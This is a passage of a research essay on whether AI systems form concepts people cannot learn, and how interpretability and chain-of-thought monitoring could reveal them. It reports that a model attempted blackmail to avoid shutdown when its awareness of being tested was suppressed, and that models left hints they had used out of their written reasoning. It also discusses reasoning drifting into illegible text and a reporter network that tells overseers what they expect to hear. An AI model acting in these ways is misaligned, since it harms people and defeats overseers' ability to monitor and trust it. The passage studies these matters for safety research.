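The best-known attempt to measure convergence is *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which proposes that neural networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things.

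A vision model turns each photograph into an embedding, a long list of numbers, and gives similar embeddings to photographs it treats as similar. A language model does the same for sentences. Huh and colleagues took 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each one, they found the ten nearest pictures in the vision model and the ten captions nearest to its caption in the language model. Their score was the average fraction of the ten picture–caption pairs that appeared in both sets. It would be 1 if the sets always matched and about 0.01 by chance if the models were unrelated.

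Language models that were better at predicting text scored higher, but the highest score was only about 0.16, or fewer than two neighbours in ten. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between that and a perfect score reflects noise or major differences. They also compared 78 vision models with one another and found that those that could do more tasks were more alike. They suggest that few ways of representing the world work for many tasks at once, that larger models are more likely to find one, and that training favours simple solutions.

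They support this with a mathematical argument about an idealised world. Suppose a model learns to tell whether two observations, a and b, occurred close together. Under certain conditions, the best such model gives them a similarity of

log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))],

apart from a constant. If a dog appears in 1% of scenes, a lead in 1%, and both in 0.5%, they occur together 50 times as often as they would by chance, so their similarity is the logarithm of 50. If a camera and a written diary each recorded every event in exactly one way, they would yield the same probabilities, and models trained on either would learn the same similarities. Real records are less complete. Huh and colleagues concede that words may not convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and that it is hard to photograph a belief in free speech.

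### Tests of the Platonic hypothesis

Large models can seem alike merely because they are large. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identify two reasons in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. First, when embeddings have many dimensions and the models are compared on few pictures, some similarity measures give unrelated models a score well above zero. Second, researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two models with 12 layers each allow 144 comparisons, but models with 80 and 40 layers allow 3,200, so the deeper pair is more likely to match well by chance.

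To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, and repeated the comparison many times. They set the zero point at a score that only about 5% of these shuffled comparisons exceeded. If that score were 0.5, for example, a raw score of 0.6 would become 0.2, because 0.6 is a fifth of the way from 0.5 to a perfect score of 1.

The correction removed much of the evidence for convergence in measures that compare all the distances between items. On one of these, the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45, but it stayed near 0.85 on the nearest-neighbour measure. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models are converging on which things are close to each other, and call this weaker claim Aristotelian, after Plato's student.

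*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this conclusion is too narrow. The paper connects all the items in each model into a single network with the shortest possible total length, then counts the links that two models share. This overlap also grew with the size of the models, so the shared structure is not confined to small neighbourhoods. Most of the trend disappeared when only links of nearly the same length in both models were counted.

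A more serious problem is that 1,024 pictures are very few. If only two of them show cars, both models will probably choose one as a neighbour of the other, however differently they represent cars. In a larger collection, a vision model might choose a car photographed from the same angle, while a language model chooses a caption about the same make. When Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the collection to 15 million in *Back into Plato's Cave*, the score for one such pair of models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models, and pairs of language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections.

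Koepke and colleagues also tried much more detailed captions, since a short caption may not mention the angle of the car. This helped, but the gains stopped somewhere between 100 and 250 words. They conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but arrange the details within them differently.

They also found that recent language models no longer became more similar to vision models as they got better at reasoning tests. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) recovered the trend in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* by using clean, detailed captions written by people. With these captions, a language model's score on a general knowledge test correlated at 0.66 with its similarity to a vision model. But they used about a thousand pictures at a time, so their result doesn't answer the objection about detail. They found no significant correlation between this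 similarity and skill at mathematical problems. This is a reason for caution about superintelligence, since mathematics is one of the fields where people already struggle to follow machines.

Even a perfect match between two systems' internal structures would not prove that they have the same concepts. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that similar structures may not represent the same thing. For instance, if one system used "unsafe" in the first sense from the dam example and the other used it in the second, they would still group nearly every dam the same way.

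Most of these studies also compare machines only with other machines, but there is some evidence about people. Huh and colleagues showed that models trained only on text arrange colours much as human vision does, which fits the evidence from colour naming. They also cite studies in which vision networks resembled brain activity or matched people's judgements of which pictures look alike. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) uses the hypothesis to make predictions about brain recordings. For example, larger models, and models trained on several kinds of data, should match the recordings better.

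### Translating without a dictionary

If two systems organise the world in the same way, it should be possible to translate between them without being told what anything means. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha et al., 2025) tests this with text encoders, models that turn passages of text into lists of numbers called embeddings. Different encoders give the same passage completely different numbers. The paper's program, vec2vec, receives a set of embeddings from each of two encoders, with no indication of which ones came from the same passage.

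vec2vec converts both sets of embeddings into a common format, and from there into either encoder's format. A second network is trained to distinguish the translations from genuine embeddings, and vec2vec is trained until the second network can't tell them apart. Training also requires that an embedding translated into the other encoder's format and back end up roughly where it started, and that embeddings of similar passages stay similar.

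In one test, vec2vec translated one encoder's embeddings into those of another, called GTR. For 99% of passages, the translation was closer to the right embedding than to any of the others in a batch of 8,192. A standard method of matching two collections of points almost never picked the right one. However, vec2vec's translations typically pointed about 37 degrees away from the true embedding, which is close enough to pick out one passage among thousands but could lose some of what the embedding contained. Both encoders had learned from human writing, and the test passages came from the same collection as vec2vec's training data.

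The approach often fails when the systems have less in common. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for Cross-Modal Alignment*, used a similar method to match pictures, sounds or medical scans with text. It worked on one collection of everyday photographs and failed on the other four collections. On chest scans, all 56 combinations of models did about as badly as guessing. The scans and the doctors' reports shared some information, but it accounted for at most about a tenth of the variation in the scans' embeddings, and the remaining variation obscured it.

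When Sun and colleagues artificially strengthened the shared part, the method often found it but reversed it, as if it had matched scans of enlarged hearts with reports of normal ones. They could usually correct this from asymmetries in the data. A small dictionary of 200 scans paired with their reports worked without this strengthening, and let them identify abnormalities slightly better than a system trained on scans and reports from about 20,000 patients. People trying to understand a machine might likewise gain a lot from a few hundred examples whose meaning they already knew.

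In *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication* (2023), Shafi Goldwasser, David Gruber, Adam Kalai and Orr Paradise examined when translation is possible in principle without translated examples. They suppose that a program can choose from a fixed set of possible translators and has a model of which English texts are plausible. Most wrong translators will produce nonsense, so the program can reject them without knowing what the original means. As a simplified example, suppose each wrong translator turns half of all texts into nonsense. Each new text then eliminates about half of the remaining wrong translators. If there were a million to begin with, 30 texts would probably eliminate them all. The theory suggests that a more complex language may be easier to translate, because a wrong translator has more ways to produce nonsense.

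The theory assumes that a correct translation would sound plausible in English. The method is therefore least reliable for the most alien thoughts, because the program might reject the right translation of something no person had ever thought and choose a wrong one that sounded familiar.

Goldwasser and her colleagues had in mind sperm whales, which exchange short bursts of clicks called codas. In 2024 Pratyusha Sharma and colleagues analysed 8,719 codas from whales in the eastern Caribbean. They found that the whales combine 18 rhythms with five tempos, sometimes add an extra click, and adjust the timing to match one another. This gives them a much larger range of signals than biologists had recognised, but the study did not establish what any of the signals mean. Language models learn from billions of words, so a few thousand codas are very little data. Researchers would also need to play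 codas back to whales and see whether the whales respond as a proposed translation predicts.

A successful translation of whale communication would be better evidence of convergence than vec2vec's results, because whales have not learned from human writing, as the models vec2vec compares have. But whales are mammals that raise young, look for food and live in families, so they have more in common with people than an AI system might.

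### Patterns that people can't see

Andrew Ilyas and colleagues gave some of the best evidence against convergence in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They took small photographs of ten kinds of object, such as cats, dogs and lorries, and chose a wrong label at random for each. They then altered each photograph's pixels very slightly until a neural network assigned it that label. A photograph that still looked like a dog to a person might now be labelled "cat".

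They then trained a new network from scratch on these photographs. The labels would have seemed random to a person, but the new network correctly classified about 63% of unaltered photographs, compared with the 10% expected from guessing. It could have learned to do this only from the faint patterns that the alterations had introduced, so those patterns must also occur in real photographs and help to predict what they show.

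Photographs altered to fool one network often fool others too. Ilyas and colleagues suggest this happens because different networks learn the same invisible patterns. If so, machines can converge on something people don't perceive, and agreement among machines is only weak evidence that they agree with people. The patterns may matter less outside this setting, since Ang Li and colleagues reported in 2023 that they were much less useful to networks that had learned in other ways. People can also study such patterns with instruments, as they do with ultraviolet light, so a pattern isn't an alien concept just because people can't see it.

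### Which concepts would become alien

Del Rivo's essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* considers whether machines would form concepts unfamiliar to us as they became more capable than people. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Del Rivo gives several reasons why such concepts might emerge. There may be many good ways to divide up the world, and ours may reflect human needs and brains. Other concepts may be more useful than ours for difficult tasks. Reality may also be very unlike our picture of it, so that a machine would move away from our concepts as it got closer to the truth.

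The last possibility is a problem for anyone who finds the Platonic hypothesis reassuring. If all capable systems converge on an accurate model of reality, and people's concepts are inaccurate, then the systems will converge on concepts people don't have. Human science has also moved toward a more accurate model, though, and physicists now use concepts that would have seemed absurd in 1800.

Del Rivo thinks machines are more likely to share some kinds of human concepts than others. A machine that recognises dogs reliably may have no better way to do it than by using the features people use. People today have much the same concept of a dog as the ancient Greeks had, but a completely different physics. Del Rivo therefore thinks machines are unlikely to develop alien concepts of everyday objects, but very likely to develop them in physics and mathematics. Del Rivo also expects machines to invent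 specialised concepts for their own purposes, as people did when they invented chess and with it the concept of a pawn, which nobody would need without the game.

This division is sensible, and it fits the finding that models agree more about broad categories than about details. But Del Rivo uses "alien" for concepts that are merely strange or more advanced than ours. In the essay's example, a modern physicist tries to explain electronics to people in the year 500. They would have found it extremely difficult, but their descendants learn it at university. Del Rivo gives good reasons to expect new concepts but much weaker reasons to expect concepts that people could never learn.

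### The conjecture that alien concepts hardly matter

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call their conjecture about alien concepts the "Principle of Explanatory Optimism". In its strong form, the conjecture is that people could understand everything important to an intelligent system's behaviour, provided the system's knowledge does not exceed a certain level of complexity. In its weak form, it is that they could understand most of it. The conjecture assumes that people can use notes, computers and good explanations, and take as much time as they need. Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't yet say how to measure complexity or what would count as "most", and they ask other researchers to make both precise.

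A single important alien concept would refute the strong form. To find one, researchers would first have to show that a pattern in the system's activations is a real concept. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three tests. The pattern must carry information about something, the system must use that information, and researchers must be able to make the system mistaken by inserting the pattern where it doesn't belong. In the dam example, they might insert the pattern for hidden seepage while the system was examining a sound dam and see whether it judged the dam unsafe.

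The researchers would then have to show that people can't learn the concept. As with the view that any thought can be translated, the best evidence would be specialists repeatedly failing to learn it when a small AI system had succeeded, though even that wouldn't prove it.

The weak form is harder to refute but less comforting. Suppose human concepts explain the system's verdict on 99 dams out of 100. By most measures, people would understand nearly all of its behaviour. But if the remaining dam stood above a city, the people there would depend on a decision that nobody understood, even though the weak principle was true.

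### From human data to superhuman systems

Nearly all the evidence for convergence comes from systems that learned from human writing, or from photographs that people chose to take. These systems may have similar concepts because they copied them from us. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that AI developers often try to imitate human reasoning, and so may produce human-like systems even if other kinds are possible. They also say their argument applies only to systems that are good at many tasks, since a specialised system could rely on shortcuts.

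If developers build superhuman systems on models that first learned from human text, those systems will probably keep most everyday human concepts, because they will still need them to talk to people. But human text can't supply concepts that no human has had. A system that discovered new mathematics by trial and error would get such concepts from that process, and its agreement with other systems about cats and cars would reveal very little about those new concepts.

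AlphaZero is more informative because it learned chess only by playing against itself, with no human games to copy. Researchers have still found familiar human ideas inside it, along with others that grandmasters had to study to learn. This is evidence for natural abstraction, but it is limited because chess is a narrow domain with human-made rules, and humans and AlphaZero are both trying to win.

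A better test would use systems that are already more accurate than specialists and learned mainly from instruments, such as programs that forecast the weather from satellite and pressure readings. Researchers could compare the concepts used by different developers' systems with one another and with those used by meteorologists. If the systems shared concepts such as fronts and jet streams with the meteorologists, that would support Wentworth. If the systems shared an important pattern that no meteorologist recognised, they would have converged on something people lack, and meteorologists could then try to learn it.

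## Whether people can learn or translate what machines know

Chess is a good subject for teaching experts a machine's ideas, because tournament results show who the strongest players are and programs have beaten the best of them for decades. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), the final version of their chess study, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for ideas that AlphaZero used and human players did not. They then tried to teach these ideas to four grandmasters.

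### Finding new ideas in AlphaZero

AlphaZero combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search through the positions those moves lead to. The search leaves a record of the line of play AlphaZero preferred and of others it explored and rejected. Schut and colleagues treated a concept as a reason for preferring one line to another. They represented it as a list of numbers, v, with one number for each activation in a layer of the network. If z is the list of activations for a position, multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives a score, v · z, for how strongly the position shows the concept. A computer then searched for a v such that

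v · z (preferred line) > v · z (rejected line)

at every step. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality runs the other way. The computer also kept the numbers in v as small as possible overall, so that most of them became zero and irrelevant details dropped out. Nobody had to name an idea in advance.

Schut and colleagues looked for ideas that AlphaZero had learned late by using positions where two strong versions of it, 75 rating points apart, chose different moves. Many of the ideas they found were familiar or applied to only one position, so they filtered the ideas in two ways.

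They first tested whether a machine could learn each concept. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that picked the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. Students that trained on a concept improved much more than students that trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. After 50 passes through a small set of examples, the students played the test positions as well as AlphaZero had after 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of ordinary training. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

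To test for novelty, they tried to rebuild each remaining v from the main activation patterns in grandmasters' games, and then from the same number of patterns in AlphaZero's games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's patterns gave the closer match however many patterns they used. This removed another 27.1%, so fewer than 2% of candidates survived both filters.

These percentages don't measure how much of AlphaZero's knowledge lies beyond people. Some candidates that failed the first filter were useless or already known, and the second filter showed only that an idea was unusual in human games. The method also searched only for concepts that a single list of numbers can represent, and AlphaZero may have others.

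### What the grandmasters learned

All four grandmasters had held world championship titles. Each first proposed moves for puzzles on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, but without verbal explanations or names for the concepts. Finally, they tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

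| Grandmaster | Correct before the lesson | Correct after the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a sensible square near the centre. AlphaZero moved the same bishop further forward, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance exposed Black's king. White could now give up the queen, usually valued at nine points, for a bishop and a knight worth six together, and still have the better game. If the pawn had not advanced, the same sacrifice would have lost. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

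All four participants improved, but that is a very small sample. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. If each concept counts as one observation, results this uneven imply a standard error of at least 0.3, so the gain is less certain than reported.

The lack of a control group is a bigger problem. The grandmasters may simply have realised that the answers to these puzzles tended to be slow, strange-looking moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, though they think it is less likely with players who search for unusual ideas every day. A control group could have studied AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions and then taken the same final test. The researchers did make this comparison with their machine students, and found that lessons on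 one concept also improved play in random positions. The grandmasters may also have learned something general about AlphaZero's style, whether or not they learned the particular concepts.

The study is still a useful proof of concept. Some of the world's best players moved closer to a superhuman program's choices after seeing only a few examples, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people can learn nothing from M − H. We can infer little about human limits from the five concepts without a gain, because only one player studied each of them, and only briefly. In her talk *Alignment and Interpretability* (2023), Kim says that coaches can spend months or years teaching such players one new thing.

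But the filters had selected concepts that an earlier version of AlphaZero could learn, so the experiment can't show what fraction of machine concepts people could learn. Chess also made the lessons easier to check, because a grandmaster who doubted the queen sacrifice could play through the moves and see that White stood better.

In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) examined a chess network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50–65% accuracy in the deeper layers that contribute most to its strength. The deeper layers may contain ideas people lack, or human concepts in a form that is harder to detect.

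### Kim's case for learning more

Kim uses the Korean word *jeong* to explain why she thinks such lessons matter. It names an affection that is more than liking and less than love, is never romantic and grows only with time. To explain it properly, she would have to teach her listeners a lot about Korean culture. People and machines have even less in common than she and her listeners do, since they don't share families or a wish to survive. Kim expects a machine's most surprising and dangerous behaviour to come from concepts that people lack, so she concludes that people must expand what they know to align AI with their values.

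Kim also argues that researchers have misled themselves by describing machines only in human terms. One popular method highlights the parts of a photograph that supposedly led a network to its answer. In 2018 Kim and her colleagues scrambled a trained network's internal settings so that its answers became random, yet the highlighted pictures looked almost the same. During the talk she showed both sets with the labels swapped and remarked that nobody had noticed.

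This is strong evidence against that method, but weaker evidence that the network was using alien concepts. A bad method could produce the same misleading pictures for a network whose concepts were familiar. Kim's conclusion is more convincing for a system like AlphaZero, which plays better than people do, showing that people have something to learn from it.

### New words for machine concepts

Schut and colleagues found it hard to say what the puzzles illustrating a single concept had in common. A player who has learned to recognise such a concept can't easily discuss it with anyone else. Hewitt and colleagues therefore propose that people coin words for the concepts they and machines don't share. They accept that a long description in ordinary language may convey any concept, but people could hardly talk about houseboats and courthouses if they had to describe a house every time they mentioned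 one. A new word also reminds researchers that a machine's category may differ from the human one it resembles.

A language model turns each word into an embedding. To teach it a new word, Hewitt and colleagues add an embedding for that word and write requests that contain it. They pair each request with one answer that suits the word's intended meaning and one that doesn't. They then adjust the new embedding until the model is more likely to give the suitable answers. The rest of the model stays fixed, so it behaves exactly as before whenever the word is absent.

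They tried this on Gemma, a language model from Google. When they used the word "ensure" to ask for answers of 400–600 or 600–1,000 words, none of the answers to the test requests were the right length. Many more were the right length when they replaced "ensure" with a new word they had trained for the purpose.

Hewitt and colleagues used another new word to request variety. They tested it by having Gemma guess a secret number from 1 to 9. Random guessing would find the number within ten tries 69% of the time. Without the new word, Gemma kept choosing 5 or 7 and had only about a 20% chance of finding the number after 100 tries. The new word made its guesses much more varied.

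Both words taught a human idea to the machine. To learn an idea from the machine instead, the researchers had Gemma score several of its own answers to each request, then trained a word on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. The word came to mean something like "good by Gemma's standards". When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely" good in this sense, Gemma wrote one in effusive language. When they asked for one that was "extremely not" good, it refused and warned about hazardous ingredients, although the training had never combined the word with "not". Gemma often gave refusals its lowest scores, so the researchers had learned something about its standards from the word. Answers to the "extremely" requests averaged 3.8 out of 5, and answers to the "extremely not" requests averaged 3.2. The difference is small partly because Gemma gives nearly everything a 4.

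Hewitt and colleagues didn't test whether people who used the word became better at predicting Gemma's scores. Until someone does, the word may be no more informative than "gloobish", Cappelen and Dever's word for whatever makes a red light flash. In a follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), Hewitt, Tafjord, Geirhos and Kim asked models to explain the new words, then replaced each word with its explanation to see whether the model behaved the same way. Some explanations passed this test even though a person would see no connection between them and the behaviour, so an explanation in plain English can be accurate for the machine without teaching people anything.

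### Reading activations as words

Researchers can also try to translate a model's activations into words it already has. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, do this for Anthropic's Claude models with a tool they call the Jacobian lens. If someone changes the activations h in one layer very slightly, the change passes through the later layers and makes some words more likely to appear in the output, either immediately or further on. Gurnee and colleagues measured these effects across 1,000 texts and averaged them:

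J = average of ∂h<sub>final</sub> / ∂h,

where h<sub>final</sub> stands for the activations in the last layer. Multiplying a new set of activations by J estimates their usual effect on the last layer, and the model's own output step turns the result into a ranked list of words. Because J is an average, the list reflects what the activations tend to make the model say in general, even if it is about to say something else.

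For example, a model had to complete the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared in the lens's list, though it was in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar questions, swaps produced the predicted answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5. This is good evidence that the patterns contribute to the model's reasoning. *J-Space*, an explainer on the Hugging Face website, reproduces a small example on an open model, so people outside Anthropic can use the method.

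The patterns that the lens can read never account for more than 10% of the variation in the model's activations. Their share of the effect on the model's output could be larger, since a small change in activations can have a large effect. To find out what the rest of the activations do, Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then said that the passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

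Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten strongest readable patterns at each point in a text, across many layers. The model could still classify reviews as favourable or unfavourable and find answers in a passage, but its accuracy on two-step questions fell to near zero. So the model seems to do much of its routine work outside the part the lens can read. They warn that it might also misbehave there in well-practised ways.

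The lens can also return only single entries from the model's vocabulary, a limit that matters more for alien concepts. An idea without its own word would appear as several loosely related words or not at all. The engineers in the dam example might see "water", "crack" and "tree" and have no way to know that all three belonged to one pattern.

Even so, the lens can uncover thoughts that a model doesn't express. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 played an office assistant and read emails showing that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the assistant down. As it read them, "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens's lists. When the researchers suppressed the patterns for these and similar words, the share of runs in which the model wrote that the situation was a test fell from 71% to 3%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, compared with none before. Its earlier good behaviour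 had depended partly on recognising the test.

### The diamond and the camera

People still have to guess what a list of words means. A direct answer to a question about the activations would be more useful. In *LatentQA* (2024), Pan, Chen and Steinhardt trained a language model to answer such questions. This training requires examples with correct answers, which people can supply only when they know the answers themselves.

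In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, explained why this is a serious problem. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what a camera will show after any sequence of actions, and the system chooses actions whose forecast looks good to the diamond's owners. A thief takes the diamond and puts a screen showing a picture of it in front of the camera. The predictor forecasts the picture correctly, so it has probably represented the theft and the screen somewhere in its activations. ARC calls this latent knowledge because the system uses the information but doesn't report it.

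The owners therefore train another network, the reporter, to read the predictor's activations and answer the question "Is the diamond in the vault?" They want it to translate what the predictor represents, but it could instead learn to report what the owners would believe after watching the video.

| What happens | What the owners believe | A reporter that translates | A reporter that imitates the owners |
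|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays and the camera works | It is there | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A thief takes it and the camera works | It is gone | "No" | "No" |
| A thief takes it and a screen fools the camera | It is there | "No" | "Yes" |

The owners train the reporter on cases like those in the top two rows, where they can tell what happened. Training penalises the reporter only when its answer differs from the one the owners would give. When the owners judge a case correctly, their answer is the true one, so training penalises neither a reporter that always gives the true answer nor one that always gives the owners' answer. Adding more cases of this kind wouldn't distinguish the two. If a case from the bottom row were included with the owners' mistaken answer, training would penalise the reporter that gives the true answer.

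The owners could add a sensor that detects screens and use it to label those cases correctly. But a reporter might then learn to output what owners with that sensor would believe, and its answers would still be wrong about any trick that also fooled the sensor.

Training might even favour imitation. To translate, the reporter has to connect the predictor's categories with human ones, which could be extremely complicated if the predictor tracks individual atoms or patterns that nobody has named. Imitation requires only a good model of what people believe, which may be simpler to learn. This concern grows stronger the more alien the machine's concepts are. ARC doesn't claim that imitation is inevitable. Its researchers wanted a training method that would work even in the worst case, so they rejected any proposal if they could describe a plausible way for it to fail.

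### Attempts at a solution

One of ARC's ideas was to penalise reporters that need a lot of computation. An imitator has to work out what a person would infer from the video, whereas a translator might just read off the diamond's location from the predictor. But if the predictor's concepts are unfamiliar enough, translation could take more computation than imitation, and the penalty would favour the imitator. In 2022 ARC awarded $274,000 in prizes in a competition for new ideas. Many of the proposals were useful, but none solved the problem.

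Others have looked for signs of truth that don't depend on human labels. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Collin Burns and colleagues searched a model's activations for a pattern that gave each statement and its negation probabilities adding up to one, because the two can't both be true. Answers read from the pattern were about four percentage points more accurate, on average, than the models' direct answers. But the owners' false belief that the diamond is in the vault is consistent too, since they also reject the claim that it isn't. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved in 2023 that many patterns unrelated to truth pass the same test. When they added a character's opinion to each text, the method sometimes found the opinion instead of the truth.

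Truth may still be easier to find in practice than ARC's worst case suggests. Alex Mallen and colleagues trained language models to give wrong answers whenever the name "Bob" appeared in a question. They trained simple detectors on the models' activations for easier questions without Bob. On harder questions with Bob, the best detector recovered about three-quarters of the accuracy lost to the false answers. This is encouraging, but the researchers had created the errors themselves, in models that already had the right answers. The test also relied on checking every answer, which nobody can do for knowledge that people don't have.

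The Jacobian lens avoids part of the difficulty because nobody trains it on human judgements. But it measures which words a model tends to output. If the model has learned in training to call the diamond safe whenever its owners would believe it is, "safe" could top the lens's list while the theft is represented in activations the lens can't read.

Christiano later suggested that people might not need a translation. They could study why the predictor forecasts a picture of the diamond in ordinary cases, where the reason is that the diamond is there, and raise an alarm whenever it forecasts the same picture for a different reason. A method of this kind was good at detecting the false answers in Mallen's models. To make it reliable, researchers need a precise way to tell when two reasons are the same, which ARC has been trying to develop. An alarm that is too sensitive would go off whenever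 someone changed a light bulb in the vault. Even a well-adjusted alarm would show only that the picture had an unusual cause, and the owners would have to find out whether that cause was a thief.

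## Whether AI systems will keep reasoning in language people can read

An alarm like this has to work on activations, which nobody can read directly. Reasoning models also write some of their working in ordinary language, which people can read without special tools. When OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026, much of what investigators learned came from text the agents had written for themselves, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. Future systems may write less of this text, or write it in a form people can't follow.

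### Why reasoning models write anything down

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. To choose each token, it makes one pass through a fixed number of layers, each of which carries out one step of the calculation. Suppose a model has 100 layers and a problem needs 1,000 steps, each depending on the one before. The model can't finish in a single pass, but it can write down an intermediate result and read it back in the next pass, so ten passes may be enough. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares this to a person jotting down the working for a hard maths problem.

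*Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper published by about forty researchers in July 2025, gives two reasons to expect that people can read models' reasoning. The first is that nearly all leading models use a design called the transformer, in which any sufficiently long series of steps has to pass through the written text at some point. This will remain true for as long as models use that design. The paper concedes that a model could still use the words in completely different senses that nobody could decode. The second reason is that models first learn from a huge amount of human writing, which gives them a strong tendency to use words as people do, though later training could weaken it.

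In the paper, researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and several other organisations called the readability of models' reasoning a new but fragile opportunity. According to TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026), the researchers, who included Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, asked developers to measure how well people could monitor their models' reasoning, publish the results, and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model.

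Reasoning can be easy to read and still leave out something important. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes measuring legibility (how easily a reader can follow the text) separately from coverage (how much of the necessary reasoning the text contains). If the system in the dam example wrote "seepage is rising, so close the dam" but had also relied on the growth of trees downstream, its note would be legible but have poor coverage.

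In 2025, Anthropic slipped hints into exam questions to test whether models' written reasoning would mention them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of the cases where it had used one, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava replied in July 2026 that a hint can shape the written steps without being mentioned in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations judged unfaithful for omitting the hint were faithful by other measures. A model can also copy a hint without any reasoning, so the test provides little evidence about problems that a model can solve only by writing out its steps.

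### Language drift

After a model has learned from human writing, developers train it further by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to correct answers. If the reward depends only on the answer, writing the reasoning in good English doesn't increase it. The model can use abbreviations, words from other languages or ordinary words in a private sense and get the same reward, as long as it can use them later. Shorter forms may even receive more reward if the developers limit the length of the reasoning.

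In 2017, researchers at Facebook trained two programs to negotiate over books, hats and balls. The programs first imitated human negotiators and then practised against each other, with a reward for getting a good deal. Their English drifted into lines such as "balls have zero to me to me to me". The researchers wanted programs that could negotiate with people, so they had each program practise against a fixed partner that still used ordinary English. Newspapers wrongly reported that Facebook had shut the programs down in alarm at their secret language. The repetitions may have worked as a crude way of counting, but nobody showed that the programs had invented a rich language.

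DeepSeek saw a similar effect in a much more capable system. In January 2025 the company described R1-Zero, which it had trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and similar problems without first showing it examples of good reasoning. The model's accuracy on a difficult mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, but its reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. For the successor, R1, DeepSeek began with several thousand readable examples and added a reward for consistent language:

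language reward = words in the target language ÷ all words in the reasoning.

DeepSeek rewarded a model for the share of its words that were in the language of the question, so 900 words of English and 100 of Chinese in answer to an English question would score 0.9. DeepSeek found that this reward made the model slightly less accurate, but accepted the loss because people preferred the result. The reward doesn't guarantee that anyone can follow the reasoning, since a model could earn a perfect score with English words in a meaningless order.

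In September 2025 Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, and OpenAI published reasoning of roughly this kind from OpenAI's model o3. Most of it was readable, but some passages repeated words such as "disclaim", "overshadow", "illusions" and "vantage" in ways that made no sense in English. The researchers could sometimes guess a meaning from context, but the same word seemed to mean different things in different places.

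Arun Jose measured how common such passages were in a study of 14 reasoning models later that year. Most of the models trained this way produced some illegible reasoning and then gave a clear answer. Claude models were the exception. The reasoning became harder to read as the questions became harder. When Jose made one model answer using only the legible parts of its reasoning, its accuracy fell by 53%, which suggests that the illegible parts helped it answer correctly. But when the model attempted the same question many times, its less legible attempts were no more likely to succeed, so some of the illegible text may have been a useless by-product of training.

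Drift happens, but it doesn't get steadily worse with every new model. In March 2026 OpenAI still described its models' reasoning as generally interpretable and easy to monitor. Developers can see drift when they read the text, and DeepSeek's experience suggests that they can reduce it with a small loss in performance. But they can't correct reasoning that a model doesn't write down.

### How a model can reason without words

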